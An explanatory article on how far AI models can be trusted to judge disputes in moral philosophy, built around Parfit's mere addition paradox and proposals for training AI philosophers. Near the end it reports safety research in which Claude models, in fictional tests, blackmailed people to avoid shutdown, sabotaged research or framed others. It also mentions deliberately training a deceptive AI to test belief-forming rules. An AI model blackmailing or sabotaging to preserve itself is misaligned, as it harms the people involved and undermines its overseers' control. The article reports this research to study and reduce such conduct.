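# How reliable AI systems are as judges of disputes in moral philosophy

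## What it takes to settle a dispute in moral philosophy

People ask language models, the AI programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, questions in moral philosophy, such as which ethical theory is right, whether an argument succeeds, or what a principle implies in an unusual case. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about how much weight the answers deserve. Some expect AI to become a good judge of moral disputes. Others hold that a model's answer, considered apart from its reasons, cannot settle such a dispute. A third view is that models should examine the arguments and leave the decision to people.

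Suppose a user asks whether a larger population with lower well-being can be better than a smaller, happier one. This question belongs to population ethics, the part of moral philosophy that compares outcomes in which different numbers of people exist, and facts about birth rates or resources would not settle it. The best-known argument about it is short and its premises seem plausible, but philosophers have disagreed since the 1980s about what to conclude from it.

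### The mere addition paradox

In *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*, the British philosopher Derek Parfit (2004) built the argument from three imaginary populations. He drew them as blocks, but we use numbers here because they make the steps easier to follow. Any number above 0 stands for a life worth living.

| Population | Members | Total well-being | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 people at 10 | 1,000 | 10 |
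| A+ | 100 people at 10 and 100 more at 4 | 1,400 | 7 |
| B | 200 people at 8 | 1,600 | 8 |

A+ is A with an extra group, whose existence costs the original hundred nothing. The inequality is nobody's fault: Parfit imagined the two groups on opposite sides of an ocean that no one had yet crossed. B has as many people as A+, all at the same level. Four claims about these populations seem plausible:

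1. A+ is at least as good as A.
2. B is better than A+.
3. "At least as good as" is transitive: if x is at least as good as y, and y is at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z.
4. A is better than B.

Claims 1 to 4 cannot all be true. An outcome x is better than an outcome y when x is at least as good as y and y is not at least as good as x. So claim 2 implies that B is at least as good as A+. By claim 1, A+ is at least as good as A, so by claim 3, B is at least as good as A. But by claim 4, A is better than B, which means that B is not at least as good as A.

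Giving up claim 4 is harder than it looks, because the argument can be repeated. Starting from B, one can add another group at a lower level, even out the difference, and repeat these steps until one reaches Z, an enormous population whose members have lives barely worth living. Parfit pictured them with nothing but "muzak and potatoes". He gave the name "Repugnant Conclusion" to the claim that some such Z would be better than a large population of very happy people.

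### Three jobs for a judge

Settling a dispute in moral philosophy requires checking whether the argument is valid, assessing its premises, and choosing which claim to give up. Skill at one of these tasks doesn't guarantee skill at another.

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true. The derivation above is only a few lines long, and a computer can check its validity once somebody has put it into a formal language. Mistakes are more likely in the wording. Rendall, in *Mere Addition and the Separateness of Persons*, says A+ seems "at least as good as" A, the phrase claim 1 also uses, whereas Parfit's own version has "not worse than". In *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?*, Parfit (2016) argues that the two phrases are not interchangeable, because many comparisons of value are imprecise. Being a fairly successful writer might be no worse than being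 a doctor, and being a doctor no worse than being a slightly more successful writer. Yet the fairly successful writer's life is worse than the slightly more successful one's. So "not worse than" is not transitive, and it does not imply "at least as good as".

The weaker claim that A+ is not worse than A changes what the argument proves. Someone who accepts only this, and that B is better than A+, must still accept that B is not worse than A, because if A were better than B, it would also be better than A+. That contradicts claim 4, but it does not show that B is better than A, and a chain of "not worse than" steps need not lead all the way to Z. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* derives "B is better than A" from the weaker claim, but explicitly adds the assumption that any two populations are fully comparable. A judge who missed that assumption would be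 assessing a different argument.

A valid argument is sound only if its premises are all true, and logic alone cannot show that they are. Claim 1 depends on whether it would have been better if the extra hundred people had never lived. Some philosophers think it would have been, because their presence creates inequality. Parfit answered with a variant in which both groups share one society and the worse-off people are deaf. It is hard to believe that they should never have existed, given that their lives are worth living and harm no one. Claim 2 has stronger support. Going from A+ to B takes 2 points from each of the better-off hundred and gives 4 to each of the others, so the total and the average both rise and the inequality disappears. Parfit thought that rejecting this claim would require caring most about the people who are already best off.

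A few philosophers, including Larry Temkin, have questioned claim 3, that "better than" is transitive, though it may look like a matter of logic or meaning. The usual reply is the money pump. A person who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little for each swap, and can end up with the original item and less money. Another problem is that if each of three outcomes is worse than one of the others, a theory that permits only the best outcome permits none of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that philosophers can also rebuild the paradox in terms of what one ought to choose, without assuming transitivity, so dropping claim 3 may not help much.

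Parfit concluded that "at least one belief must go", but this leaves open which one. Claim 1 can't be rejected merely because it conflicts with the other three, since the same is true of each of them. A reason for rejecting it must have some force before one has seen the rest of the argument.

In *Acts and Outcomes*, a reply to David Boonin-Vail, Parfit (1996) judged the beliefs corresponding to claims 1 and 2 the hardest to deny, which counts against claim 4. But he was also strongly drawn to claim 4 and hoped that somebody could defend it. Huemer (2008), in *In Defence of Repugnance*, drew the opposite lesson from much the same reasoning and called the Repugnant Conclusion a theorem. His version also removes the doubt about "not worse than". It starts with a million people at a welfare level of 100, raises them to 101 while adding 99 million people at 1, and then puts all 100 million at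 3. The first change benefits everyone who already existed, so it is hard to deny that it is an improvement.

Huemer considers an intuition a candidate for revision if it conflicts with firm and widely shared intuitions, if several independent arguments count against it, or if no other intuition or theory supports it. It also counts against an intuition if a known bias could explain it, or if a natural theory explains why the opposite would be true. He thinks all of these considerations count against the intuition that Z is worse than A. One of the biases he suspects is our inability to picture very large numbers. That explanation did not persuade Parfit, because people who cannot imagine billions of lives can still understand the belief that no number of drab lives would be enough. The bias can also hardly explain why claim 4 appeals to people when B has 200 members.

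Huemer's procedure resembles reflective equilibrium, the method of adjusting principles and judgements about cases until they fit each other. A clear judgement about a case can overturn a principle, and a well-supported principle can overturn a judgement. Two careful people can use the method and still disagree, because they may start with different judgements or hold them with different strength. In *What should we agree on about the repugnant conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2021), 29 researchers agreed, for different reasons, that an adequate theory need not avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. Some think the conclusion is true, while others doubt that it makes sense.

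### The main ethical theories, and how experts divide

A person's choice among the four claims often follows from a broader theory. Utilitarianism, the best-known form of consequentialism (which judges acts by their outcomes), holds that the right act is the one that produces the most total well-being. A utilitarian therefore ranks B above A+ and A+ above A, and rejects claim 4. A variant that uses average well-being ranks A first, B second and A+ last, and so rejects claim 1. Few philosophers accept this variant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates why with an example in which the variant counts one person in constant torture as a worse outcome than millions of people in very slightly milder torment.

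Deontology is the family of theories that require or forbid some acts whatever their outcomes. A deontologist may therefore grant that B is the better outcome and still think it wrong to bring B about. Parfit accepted that this position makes sense in general but saw little use for it here, since no moral rule forbids couples to have more than two children. He did show how much judgements about acts can differ from judgements about outcomes. If you could save a stranger's arm only by making a great sacrifice, and the only alternative were to do nothing, saving the arm would be admirable but not required. If you could also save both arms with the same sacrifice, saving just one would be wrong, though doing nothing would still be permissible. Whether an act is wrong can therefore depend on what else the agent could have done, so a judge who is asked which outcome is better and decides which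 one we should choose has answered a different question.

Virtue ethics asks what a person with virtues such as honesty, courage and generosity would do. It doesn't directly rank A, A+ and B. But virtue ethicists and deontologists still face the puzzle, because it arises for anyone who thinks that well-being matters when other things are equal.

Professional philosophers have not converged on any of these theories. The 2020 PhilPapers Survey went to 7,685 philosophers, and 1,785 completed it. Of those who answered the question on normative ethics, 37.0% accepted or leaned towards virtue ethics, 32.1% deontology and 30.6% consequentialism. Some endorsed more than one theory; the shares who endorsed only one were 25.0% for virtue ethics, 19.7% for deontology and 21.4% for consequentialism. A judge who wanted to defer to the experts would therefore find no majority view. Less than a quarter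 of the target group took part, so the exact percentages deserve some caution, but a large hidden consensus seems unlikely. Philosophers' views also changed little over time. Among people who answered in both 2009 and 2020, support for most positions across the whole survey rose or fell by less than two percentage points. Virtue ethics, up 4.4 points, and consequentialism, down 4.0, were among the larger changes.

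### How a language model produces a verdict

A language model is a large mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. Developers first train it to predict the next piece across an enormous body of text, which includes work by utilitarians and their critics, student essays and forum arguments. The model learns to continue all of them. Next, people or other models compare answers, and developers train the model to make the preferred kinds more probable. Many developers also train on written principles that describe how they want the model to behave. Developers can check arithmetic answers against a key, but no agreed key exists for disputes in moral philosophy. A model's leaning in such a dispute may therefore come from the text, the raters' tastes or the company's principles, and readers can't tell which from the wording of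 its answer alone.

The verdict also depends partly on chance. The system normally writes an answer one piece at a time, choosing each piece at random but with likelier pieces chosen more often, so the same question can get a different verdict the next time. Many current models also have a reasoning mode, in which they write out intermediate steps before answering. The rest of the text depends on those steps, so a model in this mode can work through the derivation of the paradox before it gives a verdict on B.

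Different models give different verdicts. An informal comparison, *How different LLMs answered PhilPapers 2020 survey*, put the survey's main questions to several models that stronger ones have since replaced. When asked for a normative theory, DeepSeek-R1 picked deontology, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked virtue ethics, and Gemini 1.5 combined consequentialism with deontology. The comparison lists only one answer per model, so it doesn't show whether an answer reflects a stable tendency or chance.

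### What "reliable" could mean

Doctors can measure how reliable a medical test is by finding out later who had the disease. Claim 4 can't be checked that way, so "reliable" has to cover several things, some much easier to measure than others.

Consistency means giving the same answer when the same question is repeated. If a model chooses A in eleven runs out of twenty and B in nine, a user can learn almost nothing from a single run. A model is robust if its answer stays the same when something morally irrelevant changes, such as the order of the populations in the question or whether the requested answer is one letter or a paragraph.

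A model is coherent if its answers to different questions can all be true together. If a model endorsed each of the four claims in a separate conversation, at least one of its answers would be wrong, even though nobody has settled which. *How different LLMs answered PhilPapers 2020 survey* contains a minor tension between two answers from DeepSeek-R1. The model endorsed deontology and remarked that rules guide action "even in trolley scenarios". In the trolley case itself, where turning a runaway trolley kills one person and saves five, it chose to turn the trolley and gave a consequentialist justification. A deontologist can consistently turn the trolley, but would need a different reason.

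A reader can judge the quality of a model's arguments without knowing which verdict is right, by checking whether the reasoning is valid, the premises are stated fairly, and the best objection is answered. Philosophers grade one another's work this way, and often admire papers whose conclusions they reject.

The last quality is truth, meaning whether A really is better than B. Philosophers disagree about whether such truths exist. In the PhilPapers Survey, 62.1% of respondents accepted or leaned towards moral realism, roughly the view that there are moral facts independent of what anyone thinks, and 26.1% accepted or leaned towards its denial. Even if there are such facts, the other qualities don't show that a judge has them right. A simple program that always ranked outcomes by total well-being would be perfectly consistent and robust, and so would one that always ranked them by average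 well-being. The first would rank B above A and the second A above B, so if there is a fact about which is better, at least one program would be wrong every time.

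## The case for relying on AI as a judge

Some optimists think an AI could work out whether one thing is better than another, even though nobody can look up the answer. In *Can AI do philosophy?* (2026), a guest essay for the research organisation Forethought, the pseudonymous philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog estimates a roughly 60% chance that people could, in principle, develop AIs able to answer important moral questions correctly. The essay gives no date or calculation for this estimate. It also makes the weaker claim that even AIs that miss the right answers would probably come closer to them than people do.

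Neither claim is about today's chatbots. The author thinks current models answer philosophical questions better than most undergraduates but worse than PhD students and professional philosophers. This is a personal impression, though researchers have also tried to measure how well models assess arguments. The same author's companion essay, *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026), lists conditions that AIs should meet before people leave major decisions to them. For example, the AIs should change their moral views in response to good arguments and otherwise keep their preferences stable. The author thinks current models lack this stability.

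The companion essay also uses an example from population ethics to explain why it would matter to have the right answer, and not just a sensible one. Critical-level theories hold that an extra life makes the world better only if its well-being is above some threshold. Suppose the threshold is 7 and each life counts for the amount by which it exceeds or falls short of that. In Parfit's example, A then scores 300, B scores 200 and A+ scores 0, so the theory rejects claim 1 and keeps claim 4. A utilitarian who adds up total well-being ranks B above A and gives up claim 4 instead. If the most efficient way to produce well-being is to create vast numbers of barely happy lives, Bentham's Bulldog argues, the best world according to a critical-level theory might contain only 1% of the value that the utilitarian thinks possible. The utilitarian's best world might be worse than nothing according to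 the critical-level theory. A compromise would avoid the worst of this, but it wouldn't show which theory is true.

### The ideal observer and the artificial moral advisor

Philosophers described a perfect moral judge long before anyone proposed building one. Ideal observer theory, which Roderick Firth defended in 1952, explains moral judgements by the reactions of an imaginary observer. On a common version, an act is right if this observer would approve of it. *The Artificial Moral Advisor* (Giubilini and Savulescu, 2017) lists the traits Firth gave the observer. The observer knows every non-ethical fact and can picture and use all of these facts at once. It has no personal stake and no emotions, judges consistently, and is otherwise normal.

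Leaving out the ethical facts keeps the theory from being circular. If the observer counted as ideal because its moral judgements were always correct, the theory could not use those judgements to explain what "correct" means. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002), a similar difficulty arises when philosophers add great wisdom to the list, because people who are not wise have no idea what a very wise observer would choose. Designers of an AI judge face the same problem, because they have no agreed set of correct answers to train against and so need to describe a good judge in some other way.

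Critics have also asked how people with limited knowledge could find out what an all-knowing observer would approve of. Kawall (2006), in *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories*, answered that people can predict a reaction without sharing the standpoint it comes from, just as they can predict what a bat will do without being able to echolocate. On this view, reliable prediction is enough for people to know what the observer would think, even if they can't be certain.

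Giubilini and Savulescu proposed software with some of the observer's traits. Their artificial moral advisor would gather far more facts than a person could, process them without emotion, and rank the user's options. If someone who cares about animal welfare asked where to eat, the advisor would search for restaurants that serve no meat from intensive farms. But the user supplies the principles, which makes the advisor very different from Firth's observer. Its advice always has the form "if these are your principles, you ought to do this". If one user entered total well-being as the standard and another entered average well-being, they would get opposite advice about A and B, and neither would learn which of them was right.

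The advisor might still lead people to revise their principles. Giubilini and Savulescu imagine a user who wants to be altruistic by utilitarian standards and is advised to give half their income to charity. The user could accept that large donations are a duty, settle for giving a third, or decide that utilitarianism demands too much and look for another theory. The user is then practicing reflective equilibrium, weighing their principles against an uncomfortable implication that the software produced.

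Giubilini and Savulescu also propose that a panel of moral experts set limits on the advice, so that the advisor would never recommend acts such as killing or stealing. They concede that this would make it unreliable in the rare cases where such acts are justified. That may matter little for everyday decisions, but moral philosophers spend much of their time on those rare cases, including the trolley case. Giubilini and Savulescu reject ethical relativism and regard the advisor as a first step away from it, but they leave open how software could show which principles are true.

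### Why AI might find the answers

Bentham's Bulldog offers three general reasons for thinking that AI could do this. One is that philosophy needs no physical experiments. The essay's example is Newcomb's problem, in which you choose whether to take one box or two after a very good predictor has filled them according to its forecast of your choice. Anyone who solves it will do so by thinking. An AI that thinks quickly might therefore make faster progress in philosophy than in medicine, where it has to wait for trials.

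A reader commenting on the Forethought newsletter objected that even beliefs nobody can verify usually depend on evidence. We are confident that stars still exist after they leave the observable universe because physicists built a precise theory from observations. The reader thought the same was true of ethics. This is a reasonable point about moral questions with a large factual part, such as how to treat animals whose capacity for pain is uncertain. It applies less to the mere addition paradox, because Parfit stipulated how many people there are and how well they live. In any case, the argument concerns speed, and the author concedes that it doesn't show that AIs would be good at philosophy.

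Another part of the case is an analogy with people. Bentham's Bulldog points out that humans know many things they can't check directly, such as that the universe is not five minutes old with a false appearance of age. Bentham's Bulldog thinks that some of this knowledge is philosophical. Today's philosophers know, for example, that average utilitarianism is not the right moral theory, and that logical positivism is false, although serious philosophers once believed it. (Logical positivists held, roughly, that a statement has meaning only if it is true by definition or observation could confirm it.) Evolution gave people intelligence and intuitions that helped them to reproduce, and the ability to do philosophy was a by-product. If an indirect process could produce this ability, AI developers who deliberately aim at clear thinking should be able to produce more of it.

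The analogy gives some support to the claim that AIs could acquire philosophical knowledge. How much it supports the stronger claim, that they could settle live disputes, depends on what humans have managed so far. Philosophers have ruled out average utilitarianism and logical positivism, but rejecting the average view still leaves a choice between total utilitarianism, critical-level theories and giving up some other claim. The positive answer the author names, the "thirder" answer to the Sleeping Beauty problem, is about probability and is contested, though readers who disagree with it may substitute their own example. Humans therefore provide clear evidence that reasoning can eliminate theories, but weaker evidence that it can choose between the remaining ones.

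One objection to the analogy is that moral facts may depend on us. If what is right is whatever we would value after ideal reflection, we would naturally have some insight into it, and an AI might not share that insight. The author replies that this can't explain all philosophical knowledge, since human attitudes don't determine whether God exists or what time is. The author also argues that moral facts of this kind would be easier for an AI to discover, because it could investigate what people would value under given conditions. However, this reply changes the AI's task to predicting the results of human reflection, and there might be several results to predict if people would come to value different things.

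Another difficulty is that AIs may not be conscious, and perhaps a being that has never felt pain can't understand why pain is bad. The author answers that models trained on human writing pick up many human intuitions and already agree that pointless agony is bad. If that is not enough, the author says, people should build conscious AIs for the purpose. Kawall's bat example suggests another reply: if reliable prediction is enough for moral knowledge, an AI without feelings could know how a compassionate and well-informed person would judge a case. But the AI would learn to make these predictions from human writing, which is a poorer guide to cases that people have rarely thought about.

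The remaining reason is that a world with advanced AI would have an enormous amount of intellectual labour available. Even if nobody today can think of a method that gets reliable answers to unverifiable questions, millions of capable AIs might invent one. They could fail if no such method exists, or if recognising a good one already requires the ability to answer unverifiable questions.

Philosophical skill might also come as a by-product of general intelligence. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at the AI company Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, thinks this is likely for sufficiently advanced systems. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, he distinguishes having this skill from being disposed to use it. A very advanced AI would know how humans would extend their moral concepts to a new case, but it might reason in some other way when it decides what to do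 or recommend. Carlsmith thinks getting the disposition right is the harder problem. Bentham's Bulldog is less sure that the skill would come by default, since better reasoning might only make an AI's views more coherent while leaving it with the wrong starting points.

### The escalating ladder

The first of the essay's two detailed proposals starts from the observation that people can recognise better philosophy than they can write. Many readers can tell that Parfit's work is very good without being able to produce anything like it. Bentham's Bulldog calls the resulting plan an escalating ladder:

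1. Human philosophers grade the philosophical work of a group of AIs.
2. Developers use the grades to modify the AIs, until these are somewhat better than most human philosophers.
3. The improved AIs grade the next generation, and developers use those grades in the same way.
4. Each later generation grades its successor, for as long as graders can judge work slightly above their own level.

The graders should reward skill rather than agreement with their own views. For an essay on the mere addition paradox, they might check whether the AI noticed that "not worse than" is not transitive, whether it stated the assumption that all populations are comparable, and how well it answered the best objection to its own choice. Whether it gave up claim 1 or claim 4 should not affect the grade. The author allows an exception for conclusions so wrong that the reasoning must be badly flawed, such as that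 the Earth is flat. It is harder to say where that exception ends in philosophy. Some philosophers would apply it to the Repugnant Conclusion, while Huemer defends that conclusion as a theorem.

The plan works only as long as recognising good philosophy is easier than doing it. The Forethought reader who argued that ethics depends on evidence also found this "not at all obvious". The author accepts that the advantage might disappear at some level of skill, but thinks a sudden end would be surprising, since the advantage exists in other fields and seems to exist in philosophy. Carlsmith also expects to use this advantage, and adds that researchers will need techniques for evaluating work that even the best human philosophers cannot assess. Carl Shulman, a researcher on the effects of advanced AI, described one such technique in an interview with 80,000 Hours. A weaker AI cross-examines a stronger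 one, which must lay out its argument in steps. Following a chain of logic is often easier than finding it, so the weaker system may catch errors and lies in arguments it could not have produced itself.

This works better for checking whether an argument is valid than for judging whether its premises are plausible. A grader can check a proof of validity line by line, however clever its author was. It has no such procedure for judging a premise and has to use its own sense of what is plausible. If the first philosophers share a mistaken intuition, they may take AIs with the same intuition to be more perceptive, and those AIs will then grade the next generation. Carlsmith notes that forecasters can at least test their methods on short-term or past questions, whereas philosophers never get such feedback in ethics. Even if philosophers come to agree, their agreement does not show that they are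 right.

Even perfect grading might not produce a single answer. An ideal Kantian and an ideal utilitarian could be equally skilled, in which case the ladder would produce excellent defences of both theories. Philosophers have debated a similar possibility for ideal observers. *Ideal Observer Theories of Ethics* (Taliaferro 2005) reports that Thomas Carson developed a version of the theory in which two ideal observers can disagree, while Taliaferro had earlier found no reason to expect that they would.

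Bentham's Bulldog replies that someone who becomes good enough at biology can see that evolution is true, so perhaps someone who becomes good enough at philosophy can see that a moral theory is true. Bentham's Bulldog also argues that if philosophical skill were purely formal, it would be hard to explain how people know that consistent but absurd views are false. The comparison with biology is weaker than it looks, because biologists had fossils and breeding experiments that could have contradicted Darwin. The second argument is better. It shows that good judgement involves more than avoiding contradictions, though not that this extra element is the same in every skilled thinker.

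Carlsmith doubts that good reflection leads everyone to the same answers, at least in ethics. Different species might arrive at the same science yet extend their moral ideas to new cases in different ways, and different humans might too. Teaching an AI to do ethics well could then be more like bringing someone up in a culture than like teaching mathematics. On this view, an AI can still be a good judge by the standards of a particular group, but it can't settle a dispute between people whose methods of reflection would lead them to different conclusions.

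The ladder could partly show which of these views is right. The author suggests training several different AIs and seeing where they agree, since agreement would be some evidence of truth. If they agreed on transitivity but split on claim 4, people could rely on them about transitivity and treat claim 4 as unsettled. The more independent the AIs are, the stronger that evidence would be.

### Shulman's plan

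The essay's other proposal, which Bentham's Bulldog attributes to Shulman and calls "the Carl plan", does not require anyone to grade philosophy. Developers would build several superintelligent AIs, each with its own "epistemic constitution", a set of rules for forming beliefs. These rules could differ in how much weight they give to intuitions and to simplicity in theories, or in whether they favour judgements about particular cases over general principles. The AIs would then compete on questions with checkable answers, in fields such as mathematics, physical science and forecasting. People would put moral questions to the winners and trust their replies.

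In the interview, Shulman said that developers can already write such a rule in plain language and have a model judge whether an answer follows it. Researchers could therefore try out different rules and measure which ones make AIs more accurate. As a precedent, he cited Registered Reports, a reform in scientific publishing. Journals that use them decide whether to accept a study before its results are known, so scientists gain nothing by reshaping their hypotheses to fit the data. By Shulman's account, only about half of the studies in prestigious journals replicate, whereas Registered Reports replicate roughly as often as their statistics imply. This procedural rule made a large difference even though it contained no information about which hypotheses were true.

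Shulman adds two safeguards. The set of rules should be small, because a long enough list could contain an answer to every question. Researchers should also train an AI to deceive them while following the rules, and keep only those rules under which the deception fails. They could then test the remaining rules on questions that were once hard, for example by asking whether an AI with only the evidence available in 1900 could have anticipated quantum mechanics. He acknowledges that history provides few independent tests. An AI that has learned from its mistakes about quantum mechanics has also learned something about whether nuclear weapons are possible, so that question is no longer a fair test.

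On the mere addition paradox, an AI whose constitution favours general principles would probably side with Huemer and give up claim 4. An AI that puts more trust in firm judgements about cases might keep it. If the first AI proved much better at science and forecasting, then under the plan, that would be a reason to accept its moral verdict too.

Whether an AI's success in science is a reason to trust its moral judgment depends on how far good practice in science carries over to ethics, a doubt Bentham's Bulldog also raises about the plan. Success in science may come mostly from finding simple theories that fit the data. In ethics the data are largely intuitions, and a preference for simplicity doesn't determine which intuitions to trust. Two AIs could have identical records in physics but start with opposite intuitions about Z, and no result in physics would show which had the better starting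 point.

The author replies that training a superintelligence might also improve its intuitions. For instance, people neglect large numbers because they can't picture them, and a superintelligent AI presumably wouldn't. Huemer suspects that this bias causes the intuition against Z, so removing it would test his explanation. But Parfit's answer to Huemer applies here too, since an AI that grasped the numbers perfectly might still have the intuition. The author also replies that if AIs with excellent methods in every checkable field could not get ethics right, it is hard to see how anyone could be assured that they had. That may be true, but it only makes the plan the best available, and it could still be unreliable.

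Shulman himself expects only that well-tested rules will do better on hard questions than people's current reasoning, probably by a wide margin. His historical examples include the divine right of kings, which scholars paid by monarchs defended, and the exclusion of women from professions, which people justified with false claims about what women wanted and how including them would harm society. In such disputes, an AI that was merely honest, consistent and accurate about the facts could have exposed much of the bad reasoning. The plan is most convincing for moral disagreements that rest on a hidden factual error or a self-serving argument. It is less convincing for the mere addition paradox, which has survived decades of criticism from people with little to gain from either answer and involves no factual dispute.

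In the comments on the Forethought essay, one commenter argued that people could look for relevant differences between science and ethics and adjust for them, rather than rely on scientific track records alone. A reply suggested also testing the AIs on philosophical questions where people are already confident of the answer. The commenter welcomed this but pointed out that someone would still have to decide which answers count as right, and how. Average utilitarianism could supply a test question, since few philosophers accept what it implies about torture. Claim 4 would be a poor choice, because an AI that failed the test might have seen something the examiners missed.

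## The case against relying on AI as a judge

Sceptics about AI judges have four separate arguments, which don't depend on models reasoning badly and would apply even to one that wrote as well as Parfit. The first is that there is no way to mark the answers, and the second concerns where a model's moral leanings come from. The third is that careful reflection may not lead to a single conclusion, and the fourth is that people may lose something by taking even a correct verdict on trust.

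### Nobody can mark the answers

Moral disputes have no agreed answer key, so developers can only reward answers that people or other models rate highly. When the raters are right, a model that has learned which moral claims they find convincing would earn the same marks as one that has learned which claims are true. When the raters are wrong, it would earn higher marks. Training would therefore favour the model that has learned to convince its raters, and the developers couldn't discover this from the marks.

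In *Sarah McGrath*, an episode of their bioethics podcast, Pierson and Gibert asked the Princeton philosopher Sarah McGrath how anyone could identify a moral expert. McGrath said that you can find out which of two weather forecasters is better without knowing any meteorology, by checking whether it rains, and you can judge a cobbler by the shoes. But when the utilitarian Peter Singer and the Kantian Christine Korsgaard disagree, you have only your own moral judgement to go on, which isn't an independent check. The interviewers pointed out that, as a result, people with poor moral judgement will tend to pick advisers who share their mistakes, whereas people with a poor sense of direction can still find a good guide.

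McGrath regards this as a difference of degree. She said that if all moral theorists had a breakthrough and came to agree, we might think we could tell who the experts were. She also mentioned a common belief that people who adopt more immoral policies fare worse. It is hard to see how evidence of that kind could help us assess claim 4, since no society has ever had to choose between A and Z.

Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, imagined an app that answers moral questions as readily as Google Maps gives directions. Checking the app's record seems to require already knowing the answers, and anyone who knows them doesn't need the app. Howell answered that a person might check the app on questions they judge well themselves, find that it does well there too, and then trust it on others. We also trust many scientists whose work we couldn't check, usually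 because other people vouch for them. And if we had to show that a source was reliable before it could give us knowledge, we would need a second source to show that, a third to show that the second was reliable, and so on, and we would never know anything. Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, adds that moral disagreement and doubts about reliability count against one's own judgement as much as against an adviser's.

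These replies show that a lack of direct feedback doesn't rule out trust. But extending a track record from easy questions to hard ones works only if both test the same ability, and in population ethics they may not. For a population of N people with total well-being T, a total utilitarian ranks by T, an average utilitarian by T/N, and a critical-level theorist with a threshold of c by T − cN. If two populations have the same N, all three quantities increase with T, so the theories agree. A+ and B each have 200 members, for example, and all three theories rank B higher. The theories can disagree only when the populations differ in size, as A and B do. A model could get every same-size question right while following any of the three theories, so its record wouldn't show whether to trust it on claim 4. Shulman's plan would have to extend track records even further, since they come from science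 and forecasting.

### Where a model's leanings come from

Learning how somebody came to hold an opinion can be a reason to discount it. Applied to AI, the argument runs like this:

1. A model's leaning in a moral dispute depends on the texts and principles that its developer chose for training.
2. The developer would have made the same choices whether or not the leaning was true.
3. So the model would have had the leaning either way, and the fact that it has it is no evidence that it is true.

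Street's *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006) makes a similar argument about human beings. It addresses realism about all value, not only moral value. Street argues that natural selection had an enormous influence on what people value, because creatures that cared about their own survival and their offspring left more descendants. If we had evolved more like lions, men might feel that circumstances sometimes called for killing another man's children. Realists therefore have to explain how these evolutionary pressures relate to the independent truths about value they believe in.

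If the evolutionary pressures that shaped our moral judgements have no relation to moral truth, Street says, we are like someone who sets out for Bermuda and lets the wind and tides steer the boat, and we would arrive only by luck. If there is a relation, the obvious proposal is that our ancestors survived better because they could recognise moral truths. Street thinks a simpler explanation is better. Judging that you ought to look after your children makes you look after them, which helps you leave descendants whether or not the judgement is true.

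Street argues that reflection cannot be relied on to correct mistaken evaluative judgements, because it always tests some of them against others. If most of the judgements we start with are mistaken, so are the ones we use as tests. A model that examined its own moral leanings would be in the same position, because it would have to rely on other leanings from the same training.

Two pieces of work from 2026 are relevant to step 1. *Philosophy Bench* (Brady and Mandel, 2026) tested leading models on 100 everyday ethical scenarios. In one, a sales executive demands confidential customer data before a deadline, and in another, a doctor tries to bypass the protocol to enrol a minor in a cancer study. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro then scored the responses by majority vote as leaning towards consequentialism or deontology. According to *Same prompt, different morals*, The Decoder's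 news report on the results, recent Claude models leaned furthest towards deontology, and Opus 4.7 complied with only 24% of the requests that would violate a deontological principle. xAI's Grok 4.2 was scored as the most consequentialist. But it carried out requests that other models refused, and it reflected little on whether they were right, which sounds more like obedience than like weighing outcomes. OpenAI's GPT-5 models mostly avoided moral language and went by what the user wanted.

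Brady and Mandel also ran the scenarios with standing instructions that steered the models towards deontology or consequentialism. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro shifted the most. In every model family, deontological instructions made models much more sceptical of arguments that the end justifies the means, while consequentialist instructions had a weaker, opposite effect. Perhaps safety training already inclines models to refuse, and deontology gives them further grounds to do so. Gemini refused more often after either kind of instruction, which fits this explanation better than it fits a real change of moral theory.

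Comparing different companies' models doesn't show why they differ, since the models also vary in size, training text and much else. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes how the company wants Claude to behave, sets standards of honesty well above ordinary human ones, and Claude differed most sharply from the other models on honesty. This suggests that training may have caused the difference, but an experiment that changes the training and measures the result is better evidence.

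*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports such experiments, run at Anthropic on older Claude models. In fictional situations that gave the model a reason to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime, Claude Sonnet 4 did so 22% of the time. Training on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant refused to do such things in similar situations only reduced this to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also reasoned about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%. Training on conversations in which Claude advised users about their own dilemmas worked at least as well with far less data, but only when Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit the constitution. The rate was about 1% with this step and 19% without it. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the rate of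 blackmail from 65% to 19%.

A developer's written principles can therefore change how a model behaves in situations the principles don't mention. A company with different principles could presumably use the same methods to produce different behaviour, which supports step 1 as far as conduct is concerned.

A model's behaviour doesn't show how it would judge a dispute between ethical theories. Nearly every theory condemns blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown, so a lower rate of blackmail doesn't show which theory a model favours. A utilitarian can also refuse to leak customer data, on the grounds that leaks do more harm than good. A model that refuses might still tell a user that consequentialism has the better arguments. Kutasov and colleagues found that even a model's stated beliefs depended on how they worded the question. After training on the constitution, models answered "what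 do you think" and "what does Claude think" differently, and the gap remained in Claude Opus 4.5.

The main reply to the origin argument is that human intuitions have a causal history too. A philosopher's sense that Z is worse than A came from evolution, upbringing and teachers. If such a history disqualifies a judge, it disqualifies people as well as models. Street concludes that realism is mistaken, not that nobody knows anything about value. On her view, evaluative truths depend on our attitudes, so it is no coincidence that the two roughly match. Realists have also replied to Street. In *Darwin and moral realism*, Skarsaune (2011) argues that they can accept one side of her dilemma if a particular normative claim is true and the other side if it is false. If so, evolution would add nothing to the doubts about moral knowledge that realists already faced.

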